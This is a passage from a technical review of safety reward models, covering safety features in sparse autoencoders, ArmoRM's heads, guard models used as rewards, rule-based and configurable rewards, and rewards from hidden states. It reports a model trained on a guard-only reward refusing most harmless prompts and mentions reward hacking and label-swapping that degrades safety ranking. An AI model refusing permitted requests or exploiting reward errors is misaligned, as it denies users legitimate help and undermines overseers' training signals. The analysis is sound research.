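The researchers then used the features to decide when to trust a reward. They computed typical feature vectors for each class of each quality and skipped a training update when an answer was far from all of them. The trained model won 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% with ordinary training and 54.3% when the researchers skipped the same number of answers at random. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. But the distance also reflects parts of the representation that don't affect the reward, which depends only on the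 component along *w*. The method may work because it drops unfamiliar answers, on which reward models are more often wrong.

### Safety features and what the score does with them

Finding out what a reward depends on requires changing the features and measuring how the score changes. Nadaf compared this kind of intervention with reading off the contribution of each attention and MLP part. The reading method multiplies a part's output by *w* and records the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. The intervention swaps the part's output from one answer into the other and measures how much the reward changes. The two methods did not rank the parts in the same order. Their average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. A part that appears to add a lot to a safety score may therefore be unnecessary.

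In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety features inside reward models they had trained themselves. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, the method SparseRM uses, on hidden states from three-quarters of the way up each model. The autoencoder had 16,384 directions, of which only 64 could be active at once.

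To find the directions connected with safety, they added up each direction's activity over all the preferred answers ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and computed

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

where *C* is the average total activity of a direction. The constant keeps rarely active directions from getting extreme scores. With *C* = 20, activities of 30 and 10 give a score of 0.33, while activities of 3 and 1 give only 0.08, although the ratio is the same.

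GPT-4o then read the text that activated each of the highest-ranked directions and rated the direction's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept the 32 directions rated 5. Some activate on refusals of illegal requests or discussion of data protection, and others on insults or instructions for hacking. On a random sample of 500 directions, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

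A direction can respond to harmful subjects without detecting harmful answers. The top-ranked direction, with a score of 0.59, was more active in the preferred answers, but GPT-4o described it as marking text that engages in or promotes harmful material, possibly because safe answers to dangerous questions often name the danger. For example, a racist joke and a refusal to write one both mention racism.

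Shi and colleagues used the 32 directions to find the preference pairs that teach the most about safety, swapped the labels in those pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the 1B model, which scored 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat with the original data:

| How the pairs were chosen | Safety, 0.5% of pairs swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
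| At random | 93.2% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 92.3% | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| By the reward gap | 89.9% | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By the safety directions | 83.1% | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Swapping about 500 pairs chosen using the safety directions lowered safety accuracy by 9 points, while swapping ten times as many random pairs had no clear effect. Swapping the chosen pairs did not lower chat accuracy, so the directions identify pairs that matter specifically for safety. The 3B model showed the same pattern.

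Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs to improve the data raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the 1B model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the 3B model. These gains are less certain because the standard error is about one point, and randomly swapping 0.5% of labels also appeared to raise accuracy by almost a point.

A small experiment suggests that the score uses at least one of these directions. Multiplying that direction's activity by five raised the rewards of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 in 20 chat pairs.

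The label-swapping results concern how reward models rank answers, and a model that scores dangerous answers higher may still represent harm clearly. If the training labels reward compliance, recognising a dangerous request would even help the model predict which answer is labelled as better. Fitting a harm classifier to the features of the reward models trained on swapped labels would test this. *SAFER* also doesn't include a comparison with Llama 3.2 before preference training, so it can't show which safety directions the training created and which were already there.

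### ArmoRM's 19 heads

ArmoRM shows how much depends on the head when the features stay the same. Each of its 19 linear heads predicts one kind of rating:

| Training data | What the heads predict | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 35,000 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 240,000 |
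| BeaverTails | Whether the answer is safe | 30,000 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability of code | 50,000 |
| Prometheus | Overall score | 200,000 |
| Two Argilla datasets | Overall quality; a judge model's rating | 28,000 |

The BeaverTails head is effectively a safety classifier. Wang and colleagues fitted it by linear regression to a target of 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones. Unlike a score trained only on pairs, it has a natural threshold of about 0.5 that applies to every prompt. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate this head is by itself.

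A gating network combines the heads. It reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and assigns 19 weights that add up to one, so the safety head can get a large weight for a dangerous request and almost none for a mathematics problem. Most of the heads favour long answers, so before combining them the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, chosen so that the result is uncorrelated with verbosity. They train the gating network on preference pairs, with the backbone and the heads frozen.

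Reported RewardBench safety accuracy rose from 87.8% for the original reward model to 92.2% for ArmoRM. New labels may explain part of this increase, as with the overall gain, because ArmoRM's new parts were also trained on BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF.

A developer might expect the named heads to show why an answer scored well. An informal audit tested this by using each of the 19 heads alone to rank preference pairs. A head passed if it ranked at least 65% of pairs correctly and the result was statistically significant. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's HH data, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on pairs built from HelpSteer2 ratings.

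The contrast comes as much from the tests as from the heads. Because people often disagree about the HH pairs, a head could match the majority view almost perfectly and still fail a 65% cut-off. A head that measures one quality also need not predict which answer people prefer overall. The verbosity head correctly ranked only 39% of the HH pairs, but 95% of the HelpSteer2 pairs whose answers differed mainly in verbosity.

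Five of ArmoRM's heads were trained on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with the same rating scales, so the HelpSteer2 result isn't independent confirmation. The audit also used the first 800 HH pairs instead of a random sample. The heads for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity all did worse than chance on these pairs, which could happen if most of them came from the harmlessness part of the data, where the preferred response is often a short refusal.

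If so, it is a bad sign that the head the audit calls "safety" ranked only 52% of those pairs correctly, although it was right on 87% of RewardBench's dangerous requests and 95% of its offensive ones. But the audit's names don't all match the heads that Wang and colleagues list. The audit lists separate heads for safety, harmlessness, engagement and depth, while ArmoRM has a single head trained on safety labels and none for engagement or depth. The counts of 1, 17 and 18 don't depend on the names, but the figures for "safety" may describe a different head.

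### Training data, backbone or probe?

In MRMBench, every apparent loss from preference training could be due to how the probe was fitted. On the two-class task, four reward models scored below a baseline from the same model family. Two of them, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, scored the same as a classifier that always predicts one class. The other two are built on Mistral-7B, and on the three-class task, one clearly beat the baseline and the other matched it.

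The size of any real gain probably depends on the training data and method. Seven of the reward models have Llama 3 8B in their names, and their two-class scores range from 81.5% to 89.2%, compared with 77.1% for the chat model. These models differ in more than their data, so the whole range can't be attributed to the choice of preference pairs. The backbone may matter too. The GPM reward model gained 10.5 points over its baseline on Llama 3.1 8B and 5.3 on the smaller Gemma, though that baseline may not be the model it was built from.

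Preference training could in principle make harm harder to read from the features if the preference pairs reward only helpfulness. UltraRM is the obvious candidate because it tends to prefer compliance with dangerous requests, but a classifier that gives the same output for every input can't show whether UltraRM's features have lost information about harm.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, offer a possible mechanism. They trained three models that write answers, rather than reward models, on the harmlessness part of the HH data. They then picked the 20,000 neurons (single units inside the MLP layers) whose activity had changed most, between 3% and 6% of the total. Copying these neurons' activity into the version without harmlessness training restored over 90% of the trained model's safety, while copying the activity of 20,000 random neurons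 had no effect. Many of the same neurons also mattered for helpfulness, and giving them the activity they have after helpfulness training made the models less safe. Training on pairs that reward only helpfulness might therefore disturb features that a safety classifier needs.

However, Chen and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to these neurons to predict, before a model starts writing, whether its answer will be harmful. Having the model refuse when the classifier predicted harm improved safety, even for models that had no harmlessness training. Those models must already have carried a usable signal of harm, so preference training may mostly change how a model acts on that signal.

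A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same backbone, one on safety pairs and the other on helpfulness pairs. Researchers could then standardise the features of the original backbone and both copies, train harm classifiers on several layers until they converge, and compare their AUROC on a safety dataset that none of the models had seen. If the safety-trained copy did better only at the top layer, preference training would have moved information about harm to that layer without adding any.

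## Can a safety classifier serve as a reward model, and can one model do both?

A safety classifier can serve as a reward model, but it is a poor one by itself. It penalises unsafe answers but gives little guidance on which safe answer is best, so a language model trained on it can score well by refusing almost everything. One model can both label answers and rank them by safety if its training includes labels and comparisons. In the best-documented case, adding comparisons did not clearly reduce classification accuracy, but the developers trained the whole network, and the evidence for heads on frozen features is weaker.

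### Why an accurate classifier can rank badly

If the only goal is to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, a classifier is the right tool. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* explains that when every item has one of two labels, the best ranking orders items by the true probability of the label, or by any strictly increasing function of it. But preference pairs often also require judging which of two unsafe answers is worse, and safety labels don't contain that information.

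Suppose a classifier scores four answers to a dangerous request, listed here from least to most harmful:

| Answer | Label | Classifier's probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Safe | 0.02 |
| General background with a warning | Safe | 0.01 |
| Vague harmful tips | Unsafe | 0.99 |
| Complete instructions | Unsafe | 0.98 |

The classifier gets all four labels right, with an average cross-entropy loss of only 0.015. It correctly orders the four pairs of one safe and one unsafe example but misorders the two same-label pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. Swapping the probabilities within each same-label pair would raise that to 100% without changing the loss.

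Same-label pairs are common in real data, making up 82% of Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2. A classifier that labelled every response correctly but had to guess on those pairs would rank 59% of all pairs correctly (18% plus half of 82%).

Overconfidence causes a separate problem. Pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 doesn't change their order, so it needn't affect pairwise accuracy or best-of-N sampling, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. In the table, moving from vague tips to a refusal changes the probability by 0.97, while the two safe answers differ by 0.01. The reward therefore does almost nothing to train the language model to favour one safe answer over another.

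Guard models tend to be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. When classifying answers, even the best-calibrated guard model had an average gap of 11.4 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Dividing the raw scores by a constant reduced such gaps, but it doesn't change the order of the scores.

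Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, attribute the overconfidence to training guard models only to output a label, which lets them rely on a few telling fragments of the text. Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, scores how well each label explains the whole text and compares the two scores. It is better calibrated, but that alone wouldn't enable it to tell which of two unsafe answers is worse.

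### Guard models as rewards

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, safer, with the guard model Qwen3Guard as the only source of reward. The reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both the answer and the model's written reasoning safe, and 0 otherwise. All the training prompts came from harmful categories, so the model could reliably earn the reward by refusing.

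A second version added a helpfulness reward model, WorldPM. Ordinary safe answers received their WorldPM score, while refusals could score at most −5 and unsafe answers at most −10. The table gives results for answers without written reasoning:

| Reward | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard model only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
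| Guard model and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate was calculated over all 2,210 prompts, the model trained on the guard reward alone refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts.

The combined reward fixed this, but the trained model's safety is harder to judge. The reward penalised refusals even when the request was harmful, so the model learned to respond to most harmful prompts without refusing. WildGuard classified 1.9% of its answers as unsafe, compared with 13.5% for Qwen3-235B. But WildGuard is also a guard model, and may miss some of the same unsafe answers as the one that supplied the reward.

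*ThinkSafe* (2026) uses a guard model's probabilities instead of its verdicts. The reward is

$$r=\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{safe})+P(\text{unsafe})}$$

where each *P* is the guard model's probability of writing that word as its verdict. This reward can take any value between 0 and 1, but with an overconfident guard model, most values will still be close to one end or the other.

### Several scores in place of one label

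OpenAI had earlier built a more detailed reward out of many classifiers. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model grade each answer on yes-or-no questions, such as whether it refuses, apologises or criticises the user. The probabilities of "yes" became the features $\phi_i$ of a linear reward, which they added to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

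$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

This has the same form as a linear head, except that the features are classifier outputs instead of entries of a hidden state. There were 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the policy called for a plain refusal, a sympathetic refusal or a full answer. The features can separate answers that a single safety label would treat alike. For example, a polite refusal and a scornful one are both safe, but a negative weight on criticism of the user ranks the polite one higher.

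The researchers fitted the weights to synthetic comparisons, using the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(y^-)-R_{\text{total}}(y^+)\big)$$

which falls to zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Fitting took a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response were enough. The grader had to be much larger. The biggest one answered 93.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 43.8% for the smallest.

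Human evaluators then compared three language models, each trained with a different reward:

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, but the evaluation had only 70 requests that called for a refusal and 283 that didn't. The comparison also depends on how well the human data covered the policy. The first model trained on human comparisons refused every harmless request in the evaluation because the data had too few examples of refusals ranked low. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before the final test, but some of the remaining difference may have the same cause.

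OpenAI later adopted graded safety scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward used to train GPT-5:

$$r = h\cdot s$$

Here *h* is a helpfulness score and *s* a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A serious policy violation gets *s* = 0, a fully compliant answer gets *s* = 1, and a borderline violation gets a value in between. Offering a safe alternative counts as helpful. Suppose someone asks for the exact wiring to set off fireworks from a distance. Full instructions might have *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, a bare refusal *h* = 0.2 and *s* = 1, and a refusal with advice on certified equipment *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the bare refusal is no longer the best safe answer.

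Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with refusal training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment, the approach improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious requests.

### The Configurable Safety Reward Model

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a single model to label answers and rank them. Their paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) reads a written policy along with the conversation. A policy for a game studio, for example, might allow fights and blood but forbid severed limbs. The model then predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe", and its reward is

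$$R=\log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

where each *P* includes variants such as "Safe". Training combines a classification loss with a ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}=-\log P(\text{correct label})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma\big(R_{\text{lenient}}-R_{\text{strict}}-m\big)$$

The ranking loss compares two rewards for the same conversation, one under a lenient version of the policy and one under a strict version. The paper probably misprints their order, since the printed order would teach the model that stricter rules make an answer safer. In the paper's results, the average reward for each kind of harmful content was between −2.0 and 1.5 when the policy forbade it and between 3.2 and 5.2 when the policy allowed it.

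The margin *m* sets how far apart the two rewards should be. A margin of zero worked best in tests on a smaller Qwen model, and the researchers used it for their main results. The combination of losses resembles that of the Safe RLHF cost model, but most comparisons here vary the policy instead of the answer.

The researchers built these comparisons without new human labels:

1. A language model lists specific violations within a category such as violence, and orders them by severity.
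2. It writes several versions of the rule. The most lenient forbids only the worst violation, and each stricter version forbids more.
3. A classifier applies two versions to the same conversations. The pair of rules is kept only if the stricter one almost always flags whatever the more lenient one flags.

The last step requires 95% confidence that the overlap is above 95%. Even if a pair of rules has no exceptions, the lenient rule must therefore flag at least 59 conversations for the pair to pass. In a manual check of 100 pairs that passed, 85% had the intended order.

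Both sides of such a pair contain the same answer, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt and answer cancels out. These pairs can't directly train the model to distinguish which of two answers is more harmful, although they may help it detect how severe a violation is. CSRM's training data also included about 83,000 comparisons between answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, which provide that training directly.

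For each conversation in the classification data, a language model also invented one rule that the answer would break and one that it wouldn't. Adding and removing such rules gave the same conversation different labels under different policies.

The table shows the effect of each addition. It gives F1 and calibration error on BeaverTails and on CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with unusual policies. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

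| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF pairs ranked correctly | F1, BeaverTails | F1, CoSApien | Calibration error, BeaverTails | Calibration error, CoSApien |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.4% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 76.2% | 81.4% | 0.144 | 0.169 |
| CSRM without either addition | 66.1% | 89.8% | 82.4% | 0.056 | 0.141 |
| CSRM with strictness pairs | 76.6% | 91.0% | 81.5% | 0.049 | 0.123 |
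| CSRM with strictness pairs and invented rules | 76.3% | 91.1% | 94.6% | 0.017 | 0.076 |

Llama Guard 3 was a better classifier than the ordinary chat model on both datasets but ranked fewer of the pairs correctly, so good classification doesn't guarantee good ranking.

Adding strictness pairs raised ranking accuracy by 10.5 points and improved calibration. It also raised F1 by 1.2 points on BeaverTails, 1.7 on WildGuardMix and 2.4 on DynaBench, another test with custom policies. F1 fell by 0.9 points on CoSApien, but that change is too small to mean much with 200 prompts. The large improvement on CoSApien came from the invented rules, which made classification worse on familiar policies. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures classification without a threshold, fell from 0.980 to 0.965 on BeaverTails and from 0.985 to 0.951 on WildGuardMix.

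CSRM beats Llama Guard 3 partly because it was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons, the same kind of data as the test. CSRM's 76.3% is about as good as the Safe RLHF cost model's best result on that model's own test pairs. The description of the ablation doesn't make clear whether the version without strictness pairs still trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons. If it didn't, those comparisons could account for much of the 10.5 points. Because Jiang and colleagues trained all of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their results don't show whether one head on frozen features could do both jobs as well as the fully trained model.

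The researchers then used CSRM to train Mistral-7B to follow five CoSApien policies. They multiplied its safety reward by the score of a separate helpfulness model. The figures below are averages over the five policies for one reinforcement-learning method, and the combined score multiplies safety and helpfulness:

| Safety reward from | Safe answers | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
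| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73% | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| CSRM | 81% | 4.80 | 3.87 |

CSRM gave the highest combined score for every policy with both training methods. With the method in the table, though, ordinary Llama produced safer models, so a developer who gives safety more weight than the combined score does might prefer it. The Llama Guard average is slightly doubtful because its published results for two policies are identical. Jiang and colleagues did not test specifically for reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in the reward.

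### Safety rewards from hidden states

Two studies from 2025 built safety rewards from a language model's own hidden states. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, put a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state at every layer. A gate weighs the layers:

$$R=\sum_{\ell} g_\ell\,(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

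where the weights $g_\ell$ are positive and add up to one. Although the parts are classifiers, the researchers trained the whole on PKU-SafeRLHF preference pairs, using a Bradley–Terry loss with a margin. It is therefore a safety reward model with a classifier's structure and not a test of whether labels alone can produce a good reward.

They used it in best-of-N sampling and also in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. In their version of DPO, the reward sets how much confidence to place in each pair. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, averaged over three sets of prompts from other sources and two guard models acting as judges:

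| Method | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 41.1% | 38.4% | 26.1% |
| Best-of-N with the linear heads | 25.1% | 36.3% | 14.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 25.7% | 25.7% | 10.8% |
| DPO with the linear heads | 21.4% | 24.6% | 7.2% |
| Repeated DPO with a trained 7B reward model | 17.1% | 22.6% | 4.8% |

The 7.2% is the mean of the six published results for that model, although the paper gives an average of 5.9%.

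Only the best-of-N results test frozen features, because DPO changes the backbone and the researchers updated the heads on every batch as it changed. In best-of-N sampling, the heads carried over well to new prompts for the two smaller models but hardly helped the 13B one. The fully trained reward model gave the best results in every case, but it also had the advantage of fresh answers in each round of training. That training took about 690 times the computation of ordinary supervised training, compared with about twice for DPO with the linear heads.

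Du, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, kept the backbone frozen. Their method, Safety Representation Ranking (SRR), takes hidden states from about a quarter of the way up the model, one for the prompt and one for each candidate answer. A one-layer transformer with fewer than 5 million weights processes them together. Each answer's score *s* is the cosine similarity between the transformer's outputs for that answer and for the prompt.

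The loss is designed for lists of any length, and it moves probability towards the safe answers. In the experiments, each list had one safe and one unsafe answer, which reduces it to

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{s^+-s^-}{\tau}\right)$$

where τ is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with rescaled scores. SRR thus turns safety labels into comparisons, but it never learns an order among safe answers or among unsafe ones.

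The researchers trained on 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks and tested on the rest, with answers from Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna models. The table gives average accuracy in choosing the safe answer:

| Test set | GPT-2 reward model | SRR, trained on the same benchmark | SRR, trained on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 44.7% | 88.1% | 82.2–86.4% |
| SorryBench | 54.9% | 87.9% | 77.0–79.4% |
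| JailbreakBench | 62.5% | 90.3% | 81.0–86.4% |

GPT-2 is again a very weak baseline. It is far smaller than the backbones that supply SRR's features, and it did worse than guessing on HarmBench. Beating it is little evidence of how SRR compares with a modern reward model.

The labels are a bigger concern, because Du and colleagues treated answers with words such as "sorry" or "unable" as safe and those with "sure" or "certainly" as harmful. A word search could therefore score almost 100%, and SRR may have learned to recognise refusals. The good transfer between benchmarks doesn't rule this out, since all three used the same kind of labels. On a test of social bias, where refusals are less useful, SRR scored 52.5%, close to chance.

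SRR helped less when it chose among answers the language models had written in ordinary use. Compared with taking the most probable answer, it raised the share of safe answers from 68.5% to 73.3% on HarmBench, from 65.3% to 76.7% on SorryBench and from 24.6% to 39.0% on JailbreakBench. Choosing by safety had no clear effect on accuracy in mathematics.

### Should helpfulness and safety have separate models?

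Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2 because they expected the two goals to conflict. For example, an explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help a dealer sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. They argue that a single model would have to choose the better answer and also tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, and that separate models make the task easier.

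Their accuracy figures support this only in part:

| Reward model | Meta safety pairs | Meta helpfulness pairs | Anthropic harmless pairs | Anthropic helpful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% | 74.7% | 55.4% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The safety model did badly on helpfulness, possibly because helpfulness data made up only about 10% of its training mix. Even that share improved its accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. The helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind the safety model on Meta's safety pairs and 3.7 behind on Anthropic's. Its training data included some of Meta's safety comparisons, so it was already close to a joint model. A direct test would be to train one model on all the data in balanced proportions and compare it with the safety and helpfulness models.

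CSRM's results are consistent with the case for separate models, because CSRM combines two safety tasks, labelling and ranking, whose standards for a better answer mostly match. Jiang and colleagues still used another model for helpfulness, as did Qwen3Guard's developers in their combined reward and both OpenAI teams. The evidence supports using one model for safety labels and safety rankings, with a separate score for helpfulness.

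One frozen backbone can support both a safety head and a helpfulness head. The heads can use the same stored vectors, and training one can't make the other worse because they share no trained weights. Developers still have to resolve conflicts between safety and helpfulness when they combine the two scores. Multiplying them would give the Ponzi explanation 0.21 and the refusal to the car dealer 0.19, almost the same reward. Under Llama 2's rule, unless annotators had tagged the prompt as risky, the explanation would keep its full helpfulness score of 0.98 because its safety score is above the 0.15 threshold.
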